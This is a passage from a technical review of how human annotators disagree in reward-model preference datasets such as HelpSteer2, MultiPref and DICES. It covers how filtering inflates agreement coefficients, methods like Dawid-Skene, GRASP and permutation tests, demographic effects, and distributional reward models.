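*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., ICML 2025) provides the most detailed counts of contested pairs. It examines every individual vote in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The table compares its results with figures from other datasets. Figures published before 2025 are marked as historical because the annotators were judging responses from much weaker models than today's.

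| Dataset and date of figure | Source | Labels per pair | Who was compared with whom | Ties | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 2020 (history) | Ouyang and colleagues | At least 2 for the check | Researchers with each other | Not stated with the figure | 73 ± 4% agreement |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | Ouyang and colleagues | At least 2 for the check | Training labellers with each other; held-out labellers with each other | Not stated with the figure | 72.6 ± 1.5%; 77.3 ± 1.3% agreement |
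| HH-RLHF, 2022 (history) | Bai and colleagues | 1, plus researchers' labels on about 320 examples | Researchers with crowdworkers | Left out, with the weakest preferences | About 63% agreement |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, 2024 (history) | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5 per response | Annotators with each other | Equal ratings possible | Weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the release |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 (history) | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5 for most pairs | Annotators with each other | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
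| MultiPref, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | Annotators with each other | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% contested |
| HelpSteer2, preferences from ratings, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 5 | Annotators with each other | Equal ratings possible | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% contested |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Annotators with each other | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |

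If the choices were balanced and had no ties, the percentages for the summarisation and InstructGPT data would correspond to kappas between about 0.45 and 0.55. Ouyang and colleagues considered their agreement rates quite high for such a complex task. They screened the training labellers for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. They did not screen the held-out labellers, but those labellers agreed more often. Agreement is therefore a poor proxy for the qualities they screened for, unless the two groups judged pairs of different difficulty.

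The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers for HH-RLHF corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The crowdworkers were choosing replies in their own conversations, while the researchers were judging those conversations from outside. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar work. They also suspected that the sample of about 320 examples was unusually bad, since their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone gives the 63% a margin of about five percentage points either way.

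These older percentages are not a reliable guide to how much annotators disagree about current models' responses. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses scored highly. They give several possible reasons, including that good responses are harder to tell apart and that the training data contained few of them. If the first reason is right, agreement should fall as models improve, unless annotators also become more skilled.

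### Datasets with one label per pair

The ordinary HH-RLHF data have one label per pair, from the crowdworker who was chatting with the model, so they don't allow a direct estimate of agreement. An agreement figure exists only because Anthropic's researchers relabelled some of the pairs. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so even a perfect record of their votes would cover only a narrow range of people.

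PRISM has a much broader pool, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). But participants judged responses in their own conversations, so usually only one person rated each response. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM between one person's scores on similar prompts, not between different people's scores. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has the same limitation because users vote on answers to their own prompts. The first HelpSteer dataset also had one annotator per response.

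Other datasets have several judgments of the same responses, but they suit different purposes. AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, has multiple judgments per pair, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its prompts come from synthetic instruction datasets, not real users. MT-Bench is a set of fixed questions for evaluating models, so agreement on it is weak evidence of agreement in typical training data. Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotators in five countries, is most useful for comparing groups, which requires knowing who made each judgment.

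Datasets annotated by language models, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain no human disagreement, and their labels can look very reliable. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. Agreement between people and models reached 90.33% in the best case.

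A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without representing how they differ. If each person has an 89% chance of picking the majority's choice on every pair, two people agree about 80% of the time, but a model that always picks it agrees with each person 89% of the time. Something similar may have happened with HH-RLHF, where the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. People can agree with a model's labels at a high rate even if a minority of them repeatedly disagree with it.

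### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. Annotators could call a pair a tie, or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs were contested. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268.

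For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They subtracted one response's helpfulness rating from the other's, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. 24% of pairs were contested under the same definition, and the weighted kappa was 0.389. Zhang and colleagues also write that disagreement affects over 30% of examples "across both datasets", which is true of the two combined (about 31%) but not of HelpSteer2 alone.

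By excluding slight preferences, the definition leaves out many near-ties. If two annotators find A slightly better and two find B slightly better, the pair does not count as contested. It does count if one of the four finds A significantly better, so the definition does not require strong feelings on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter count, which includes only pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. By this count, the rate is 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, which reverses the order of the two datasets. About a quarter of the contested pairs in MultiPref meet the stricter definition, compared with more than 60% in HelpSteer2.

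That reversal may come from the scales. A MultiPref annotator had to say that a response was significantly better, whereas for HelpSteer2 a two-point gap between separate ratings was enough. Annotators who rate responses separately can also give both the same score despite slightly preferring one, which would lower HelpSteer2's broader count. The datasets also used different annotators and prompts. MultiPref had 189 annotators from the recruitment site Prolific and included prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 US-based annotators from the data company Scale AI and left out most coding prompts. The figures are therefore not evidence that one group was more divided than the other.

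### What filtering does to agreement

The public version of HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 pairs. Its creators removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings for a response differed by more than two points. A study of disagreement that uses this version therefore misses many of the most contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues put back samples that had been left out, which gave them 12,000 pairs.

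Other filters came before that one. Three annotators first rated each response, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, the team recruited two more. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average. If every extra recruitment added exactly two people, about one sample in five needed more annotators.

The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most. The data company removed annotations from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others, clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, and had people review every annotation at least twice. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the team removed samples whose ratings still differed widely. In total, the filtering removed about half of all annotations.

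Some of this increase probably reflects better work, since clearer guidelines should prevent misunderstandings. But keeping the most similar votes raises agreement even if nothing else improves. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one, so a developer who keeps the three most similar votes will always find perfect agreement, even if all five people chose at random. Removing annotators who often disagree with the others has a similar drawback, because it excludes people with a consistent minority view along with the careless ones.

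HelpSteer2-Preference reports how agreement between annotators rose as the data was filtered. Weighted kappa for the raw votes was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs whose three scores spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three scores, rounded the result to a whole number, and removed the 22% of remaining pairs that rounded to zero, bringing kappa to 0.878.

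The coefficients don't show that these rules together removed every pair on which annotators chose opposite responses. The scale has no zero, so two scores that favor the same response differ by at most two points, as 1 and 3 do. The first rule removed the 10% of pairs with a wider gap, so annotators had chosen opposite responses on all of them. Among the remaining pairs, annotators who chose opposite responses could only have given a mix of −1 and 1, such as −1, −1 and 1. The average of such a mix always rounds to zero, so the second rule removed these pairs too.

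On the 7,118 pairs left after filtering, the votes that the builders kept are unanimous about which response is better. The final kappa is below 1 only because annotators differed about how much better it was. Before filtering, an estimated 30% or so of the pairs had votes on both sides (10% of the pairs plus 22% of the other 90%). This is a minimum for the raw votes, because the builders had already dropped the scores furthest from the rest on pairs with four or five annotators.

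The 30% figure is higher than the 24% that Zhang and colleagues found for HelpSteer2, but the two are compatible because the 30% includes pairs with only slight preferences on each side and comes from forced comparisons instead of ratings. Removing the 22% of pairs that came out at zero increased weighted kappa by only 0.035, even though the retained votes were split on every one of those pairs. Slight preferences for opposite responses have little effect on weighted kappa.

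HelpSteer3-Preference uses nearly the same rules, with more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. It attributes its kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and high-disagreement samples. It compares this with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the 0.878 excludes pairs whose votes average to zero, while the 0.890 includes them. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843. HelpSteer3-Preference gives no kappa for the unfiltered votes alongside these figures.

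Split votes can remain in a dataset that has a high agreement coefficient after filtering. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count HelpSteer3 among the datasets in which a substantial fraction of comparisons receive split votes, and use those votes as soft labels. The HelpSteer3 team, however, excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward model training. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, this left only pairs on which the retained votes all favour the same response.

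There are practical reasons to filter. HelpSteer2 did so to avoid training the reward model on noisy labels. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF. The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, since HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models. RewardBench also has one correct choice for each pair, so it gives a model no credit for recognising that people disagree.

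Wang and colleagues set a two-point limit on differences between annotators in HelpSteer2. They noted that differences can come from subjectivity or individual preferences as well as from misunderstandings, and kept smaller ones partly for that reason. The limit is a compromise between noise and lost data, but it does not distinguish a pair that deeply divides people from one that somebody misread.

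### How much disagreement there is

The counts are fairly strong evidence that when three to five people judged the same responses in HelpSteer2 or MultiPref, they chose opposite responses on at least a quarter to two-fifths of the pairs, depending on the dataset and how disagreement is defined. Strong preferences on both sides were less common, at 11% to 15% of pairs. These shares count pairs on which a small panel disagreed, so they would be higher with more annotators, and they don't measure how the wider population is split.

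The older percentages are more ambiguous. An agreement rate of 73%, as in the summarisation data, could come from annotators who split 84 to 16 on every pair, or from annotators who are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. The difference matters to a developer who wants to find contested pairs, but only several votes on each pair could reveal it.

The figures also do not support ranking the datasets from most to least divided. The weighted kappas for HelpSteer2 range from 0.389 for preferences derived from ratings, through 0.489 for direct comparisons, to 0.878 for the comparisons that remained after filtering. These values span most of the range in the table, even though the annotations cover largely the same responses. Comparing HelpSteer3 with MultiPref would require an unfiltered figure for HelpSteer3.

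Even the 39% for MultiPref could arise without annotators holding different views. If four annotators agreed on the better response in every pair but each chose the wrong one by mistake 12% of the time, their choices would differ on about 39% of pairs. The error rate would have to be somewhat higher to give 39% under Zhang and colleagues' definition of disagreement, which excludes splits between slight preferences. Random choices on about 45% of pairs, with perfect agreement on the rest, would also give 39%.

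## Differences between individual annotators and between groups

Random mistakes could explain all the contested pairs in MultiPref. If the dataset identifies the annotators, a developer can check whether the same few people cast most of the dissenting votes and whether their dissent follows a pattern. If it also records each annotator's age, gender or country, the developer can compare groups too.

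### Agreement with the rest of the panel

The simplest diagnostic is how often an annotator agrees with the other people who judged the same pairs. For an annotator who labelled n pairs, the rate is

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i}{k_i-1}$$

Here k_i is the number of people who labelled pair i, including her, and s_i is how many of the other k_i − 1 agreed with her.

The formula leaves out the annotator's own vote because including it would inflate the rate. If three annotators vote by coin toss, each matches the majority of all three 75% of the time, because she is outvoted only when both of the others vote the other way. When her own vote is left out, the rate is 50%. In a panel of five, the inflated rate is 69%, so including the annotator's own vote would also raise the rate more for people who worked in small panels.

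Agreement rates for individual annotators are noisy. If each label counts as one match or mismatch, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the agreement rate and n is the number of labels. For an annotator who agrees with the panel on 30 of 50 pairs, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which includes both the 50% expected from choosing at random and the 73% rate at which OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on summaries. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 600 labels.

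In a large workforce, some annotators will have low agreement rates by chance. If 1,000 annotators all have a true agreement rate of 73% with the panel and label 50 pairs each, about 30 of them will score 60% or lower. MultiPref's rates are more precise because its 189 annotators labelled about 210 pairs each on average, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points for a rate of 60%. Annotators who receive mostly close calls will also agree less with the panel, so a fair comparison is with how often the others agreed with each other on the same pairs.

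### Carelessness or a minority preference

Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 pairs on which the rest of the panel is unanimous. On 40 of the pairs, the panel prefers a long answer to an equally accurate short one. Ana reads everything but likes short answers, so she disagrees with the panel on those 40 pairs and agrees on the other 60. Ben reads only 20 pairs and agrees with the panel on those. He clicks at random on the other 80 and matches the panel on about half of them. Both agree with the panel on about 60% of pairs.

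HelpSteer2's filter for people who consistently disagreed with others would remove both Ben and Ana. The developer would lose very little by removing Ben, but removing Ana would discard a consistent preference.

It is safer to identify careless annotators by signs that don't depend on agreement. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations and removed 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited, using attention checks, a minimum completion time and a check for uniform answers. These methods would probably remove Ben and keep Ana.

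#### The Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model (1979) is the classic method for estimating annotators' reliability. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator reports it with her own error rates. For preference pairs shown in random order, these rates mostly reduce to one number, the probability p that the annotator picks the truly better response.

Fitting the model alternates between two steps. The algorithm first treats the majority labels as the truth and estimates each annotator's p from how often she matches them. It then recalculates how likely each response is to be the better one, giving each annotator's vote the weight

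$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A vote from an annotator with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, while one from Ana, with p = 0.6, has a weight of 0.41. Suppose Ana and a like-minded colleague choose a short answer and someone with p = 0.9 chooses the long one. A majority vote favours the short answer, but Dawid-Skene gives the long answer an 80% chance of being better.

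The weight is negative when p is below 0.5. An annotator who rejects the panel's choice on 70% of pairs gets a weight of −0.85, so her vote for a response counts as evidence against it. This makes sense if the task has a right answer and she has misunderstood the buttons, but not if she has different tastes.

Ana and Ben get the same p, so the model cannot distinguish them. Later models in this tradition also assume a single correct label. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, MACE, as estimating raters' relative trustworthiness to combine their labels more accurately.

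#### Models with individual preferences

A model can instead give each annotator her own preferences. In a simple version, annotator j chooses A over B with probability

$$\sigma\big(m + w_j(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here m is the pooled margin, ℓ is the length of a response, and w_j is how much more annotator j likes length than the average person does. Ana's w would be strongly negative. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps w close to zero unless an annotator's labels give good evidence for another value. Without the penalty, the model would fit Ben's random clicks as if they were preferences.

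Richer versions don't need the developer to choose features such as length. Aroyo and colleagues report that a 2022 system by Davani and colleagues, which uses one shared network and makes a separate prediction for each rater, improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

### Predicting an annotator's other labels

A developer can check whether an annotator has preferences of her own by testing whether some of her labels help predict the rest. The developer trains a pooled model on everyone else's labels, then randomly splits hers into two halves, keeping near-identical prompts in the same half to prevent leakage. The developer fits a personal model on one half and tests both models on the other.

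The pooled model predicts the panel's choice, so it gets about 60% of the held-out labels right for both Ana and Ben. The first half of Ana's labels includes about 20 choices between a long and a short answer. That is enough for her personal model to learn her preference and get nearly all of her held-out labels right. Ben's clicks follow no pattern, so no personal model can be expected to beat 60%.

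Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so it can make even Ben look as if he has preferences of his own. If the pooled model assigns 95% probability to the panel's choice each time, its average loss on Ben's labels is 1.23. A model that uses only Ben's 60% rate of agreement with the panel has a much lower loss, 0.67, even though it includes nothing about his preferences. A fair test for individual preferences therefore compares against a pooled model that also estimates each person's reliability, as Dawid-Skene does.

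Real differences are less clear-cut than Ana's. Suppose the personal model gets 35 of 50 held-out labels right and the pooled model gets 30. If their predictions differ on 15 labels, the personal model is right on ten of these and the pooled model on five. Even if each model were equally likely to be right on those 15, the personal model would get ten or more of them right 15% of the time. Fifty labels may therefore be too few to classify one person, but adding up the gains over hundreds of annotators can still show that lasting differences exist.

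Careless habits can also produce a gain, because someone who always clicks the longer response or the first one without reading is easy to predict. Developers can guard against the habit of clicking the first response by randomising the order and leaving position out of the personal model. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the annotator may care about something the model doesn't represent.

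### Shuffling the names

A permutation test checks whether annotators differ more than they would by chance. The developer randomly reassigns the votes on each pair among the people who judged it, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Each shuffle preserves the split on each pair and the number of labels per person, but breaks the link between one person's votes on different pairs. If hardly any shuffles produce a total held-out gain as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real gain.

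In a small example, three annotators judge the same 12 pairs, every vote splits two to one, and one annotator casts nine of the 12 dissenting votes. If the annotators' names were shuffled at random within each pair, each annotator would dissent four times on average, and one of them would dissent nine or more times in only 1.2% of shuffles.

That result is good evidence that one annotator differs from the others, but either Ana or Ben could produce it, since careless people also dissent often. The held-out gain is a more informative test statistic, provided the pooled model accounts for reliability.

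Shuffling votes within pairs requires at least two votes per pair, so it can't be used on most of PRISM. Held-out prediction still works there for annotators who gave enough labels.

### Comparing groups on the same items

Comparisons between groups can mislead if the groups judged different prompts and responses, as they may have in PRISM, where participants rated their own conversations. Suppose older and younger participants both choose the longer answer 70% of the time on medical questions and 50% of the time on coding questions. If 80% of the older group's questions are medical and 20% are about coding, and the younger group's proportions are reversed, the older group will choose the longer answer 66% of the time and the younger group 54%, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the prompts.

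Researchers can avoid this by giving every group the same items. In DICES-350, the part of the DICES dataset designed for comparing groups, every rater judged all 350 conversations. Ali and colleagues drew each participant's items at random from a common pool. Where people chose their own prompts, a researcher can compare groups within a topic, but inaccurate topic labels make this adjustment less reliable.

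Even when people judge the same items, they can express only the differences that the responses allow. According to Ali and colleagues, the study behind Community Alignment found that 21 leading language models varied significantly less in their preferences than some 15,000 people across five countries. Groups that would disagree sharply over a wider choice may therefore pick the same answer when shown two similar ones from such models. Agreement between groups on a particular dataset is thus weak evidence that they want the same thing.

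### The GRASP framework

Prabhakaran and colleagues developed GRASP to test whether people in a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Within-group agreement is Krippendorff's alpha calculated from pairs of raters in the same group. Cross-group agreement is a version of alpha that pairs each member with people outside the group. GRASP divides one by the other:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{within}}}{\alpha_{\text{across}}}$$

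Both coefficients are needed because high agreement within a group may only mean that the task is easy for everybody, and low agreement that it is hard for everybody. An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. Above 1, members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and below 1 they agree more with outsiders, so the group label does not identify people with a shared view.

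GRASP tests whether an index is unusual by comparing it with the values for randomly formed groups. It keeps each rater's votes fixed, shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculates the index many times. A group of nine people will often look united or divided by chance, and the random groups of nine show how often this happens. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading because they treat 350 ratings from one person as 350 independent observations.

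Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to two datasets, neither of which contains preference pairs. DICES-350 contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The analysis covers the 104 US raters who passed the quality filter. D3 contains 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness. The table gives some of the results.

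| Group | Raters | Within-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index | Unusual compared with random groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | Only before correction for many tests |
| DICES, White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| DICES, White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | Only before correction |
| DICES, Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | Only before correction |
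| D3, North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 | Yes |
| D3, Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 | Yes |
| D3, "Sinosphere" (China and its cultural neighbours) | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 | No |

In DICES, age and gender made no significant difference by themselves. White men agreed with each other unusually often and White women unusually rarely, so these effects partly cancelled out when the analysis combined the two groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to a shared tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one. Regional differences in D3 were much clearer, partly because it had far more raters.

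The index exaggerates these differences because it is a ratio of two small agreement coefficients, so a small gap between them produces a large ratio. North Americans have an index of 1.307, but their agreement coefficients are 0.143 with each other and 0.110 with outsiders. If chance disagreement is about the same in both comparisons, two North Americans disagree only about 4% less often than a North American and an outsider do. For Latine raters in DICES, the difference is about 3%.

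#### Many tests and small groups

The DICES analysis covers ten single groups (three by age, two by gender and five by race) and ten combinations of race and gender. It tests two coefficients and an index for each, for a total of 60 tests. GRASP's p-value counts only the shuffles that are more extreme in the observed direction, so about one test in ten would fall below 0.05 even if there were no real differences. The analysis found 17 such results, compared with about six expected by chance.

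The excess suggests that some of the differences are real, but the 17 results are not independent because the three figures for a group overlap. Prabhakaran and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to decide which results to trust. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i where the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and keeps everything up to that rank. This aims to limit false discoveries to 5% of the results it keeps. Of the 17 results, only the index for White men and the cross-group agreement of Latine women remained significant.

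Even the result for White men comes from only nine people. Some combinations of race and age in DICES have only two raters, and therefore a single pair to compare, so the analysis excluded them.

D3 is much larger but has the same problem in places. The 41 people who identified as neither men nor women have an index of 2.17, among the highest in the study. They were spread over roughly 130 batches of comments, so random assignment would have put only about six pairs of them in the same batch. The paper's text lists this result as significant after correction, but its table marks it as significant only before correction.

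Multilevel models are a more cautious way to handle small groups because they pull each group's estimate towards the overall average unless there is enough data to support a difference. They also show how uncertain each estimate is. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the interval for one combination of ethnicity and gender runs from −3.8 to 3.1, which is too wide to tell even whether the effect is positive or negative.

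#### Coefficients and filters

The choice of measure can change whether a group appears to agree more or less than others. White raters in DICES had a fairly low alpha of 0.145, but Aroyo and colleagues found that they agreed significantly more than other groups by plurality size, the share of a group that picks its most popular answer. Plurality size isn't corrected for chance, so it is higher for a group that calls most conversations safe.

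Quality filters can also change the makeup of the groups being compared. In DICES, the filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. It removed none of the 22 Latine raters, who had the highest within-group agreement of any racial group after filtering. The men may well have been less careful, but researchers should repeat the group comparison with the removed raters included to see whether the filter created part of the difference between groups.

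The DICES safety label amplifies rater errors. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" meant the conversation was labeled unsafe. If a rater mistakenly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, she will label a harmless conversation unsafe about 15% of the time.

DICES has a larger difference between the raters and trust and safety experts. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations, with the experts saying unsafe and the majority saying safe on 30%, and the reverse on 4%. This suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard, which is unsurprising because their team writes the rating guidelines.

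### Ratings from the United States and Germany

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany between September 2024 and January 2025. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The study took the responses from an older model without safety training so that some would be offensive. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and their ratings differed on 85.3% of the pairs. Even a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement here, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates of contested pairs in preference datasets.

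They estimated the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country together, allowing for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. According to the abstract, men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This percentage comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 and is easy to misread as a drop in the score. If women have a 50% chance of giving a rating above some level, men have a 45% chance.

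The other significant effects are mostly of similar size. With a starting point of 50% in each case:

| Rating | Comparison | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
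| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, although German participants read machine-translated versions of the responses.

Ali and colleagues tested 70 effects and report no correction for the number of tests. Seven had p-values below 0.05, and three or four would be expected by chance. After applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to their published p-values, five effects remain significant, but neither political difference does. The effects of gender, ethnicity and age are better supported, but the political ones need replication.

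Agreement within the groups was modest. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. The paper doesn't report matching figures for agreement across groups, so it can't be used to calculate a GRASP index. The figure for Black raters rests on little data. The sample included 138 Black participants who rated five items each, which would give only about a hundred pairs of ratings where two of them rated the same item.

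#### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. An automated judge scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'.

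These gaps appeared across all seven models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every model learned from the same two sets of ratings in each comparison. Any two samples of people will differ somewhat, and the experiment included no models trained on randomly formed groups. It therefore cannot show whether the gap between men and women was larger than the gap between two random halves of the sample would have been.

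The same study compared ways of combining raters' labels. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority rating. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples, which might explain the gain. Averaging is a better comparison with majority voting because both produce one rating per item, and averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from information that a majority vote discards.

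### How much demographic labels explain

Even a substantial gap between groups can explain very little of the disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer the cautious answer. If a vote for that answer counts as 1 and a vote against it counts as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The variance between the two group averages is 0.01, so group membership explains 4% of the total variance and the other 96% is within the groups.

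Neither Ali and colleagues nor Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the variation this way, but the effects Ali and colleagues report allow a rough estimate. Their statistical model assumes an underlying continuous scale on which the unexplained variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. The gap between men and women on toxicity is 0.197 on that scale. Since the participants are split nearly evenly between men and women, this adds a variance of about 0.01, or 0.3% of the total. The gap between Black and other participants on sensitivity, one of the largest in the study, accounts for about 0.7%. Both shares would be smaller if the total included differences between participants.

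GRASP also reports small gaps between within-group and cross-group agreement. In these datasets, people who share a demographic label disagree with each other nearly as much as they disagree with anyone else. The evidence is good for broad demographic categories in safety and offensiveness ratings, but weaker for preference pairs, where most datasets lack either annotator demographics or items rated by more than one annotator.

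The remaining variation includes lasting differences between individuals, but also slips and reactions to particular items that a person might not have again. Ali and colleagues' data cannot separate these, because each person gave only five ratings, all on different items. An agreement rate of 60% for one of their participants would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. DICES is much better suited to studying individuals, because its 350 ratings per person reduce the standard error to 2.6 points.

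Demographic labels explain so little partly because they measure people's values indirectly. Aroyo and colleagues describe them as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. *Hidden Consensus*, a study of feedback from Malaysian participants, warns against treating "Malaysian users" as one group with the same preferences. It cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. Ethnicity predicts this view better than nationality does, since 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, but assigning that view to every Malay user would still be wrong for about one in four.

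Group labels remain useful for checking who is on the panel. On a response that divides people almost evenly, a shift from 50% to 45% can change the majority, so a mostly male panel may return a different label from a balanced one. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting information about annotators so that developers can assign items evenly and reweight the votes. Reweighting corrects the average but doesn't show what a particular annotator prefers. Her own labels are a much better guide to that, if there are enough of them.

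## Reward models that predict a distribution

Many preference datasets don't record which annotator gave each label, so researchers can't use them to infer an individual annotator's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning (DPL) to look for hidden context in such data, where each preference pair has a single anonymous label. DPL predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which should be wide when people's judgments of the response depend on information the model doesn't have.

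### How DPL works

DPL takes a prompt and one response as input, like an ordinary reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues started from Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer. The mean-and-variance version of DPL has two outputs instead of the usual one, and the categorical version has ten.

The model's predicted probability that an annotator picks A over B is the probability that a score drawn at random from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scores. Afterwards, a developer can read off each response's mean reward and reward variance.

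The reward variance in DPL is meant to capture variation that more data would not remove, so the predicted distributions need not narrow to single points even with infinite data. This differs from uncertainty caused by limited training. If a model is trained on only a few hundred pairs, most of its scores will be uncertain, but more data would reduce that uncertainty.

### The mean-and-variance model

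In this version, each response's score follows a normal distribution. The first output is the mean, μ. The second passes through the function ln(1 + e^z), which keeps it positive, and becomes the standard deviation, s. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the annotator chose A, the loss is

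$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Fang and colleagues trace this formula to a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The Bradley-Terry model is similar, but it assumes the same fixed amount of noise for every response.

Suppose A has the higher mean, and both responses have the same standard deviation:

| Difference between the means | Standard deviation of each response | Predicted chance of choosing A |
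|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

A 68% chance can therefore mean that A is clearly better on average but judgments vary widely, or that A is only slightly better and judgments vary little.

Unexpected choices push the model towards wider distributions. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, a choice of B adds 2.54 to the loss when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 1.14 when they are 1.5. The wider distributions also increase the loss from a choice of A, from 0.08 to 0.38. If the means stayed fixed, the wider distributions would give the lower average loss once more than about 18% of annotators chose B. But the model can also reduce its loss by moving the means closer together, and this one pair gives no reason to prefer either adjustment.

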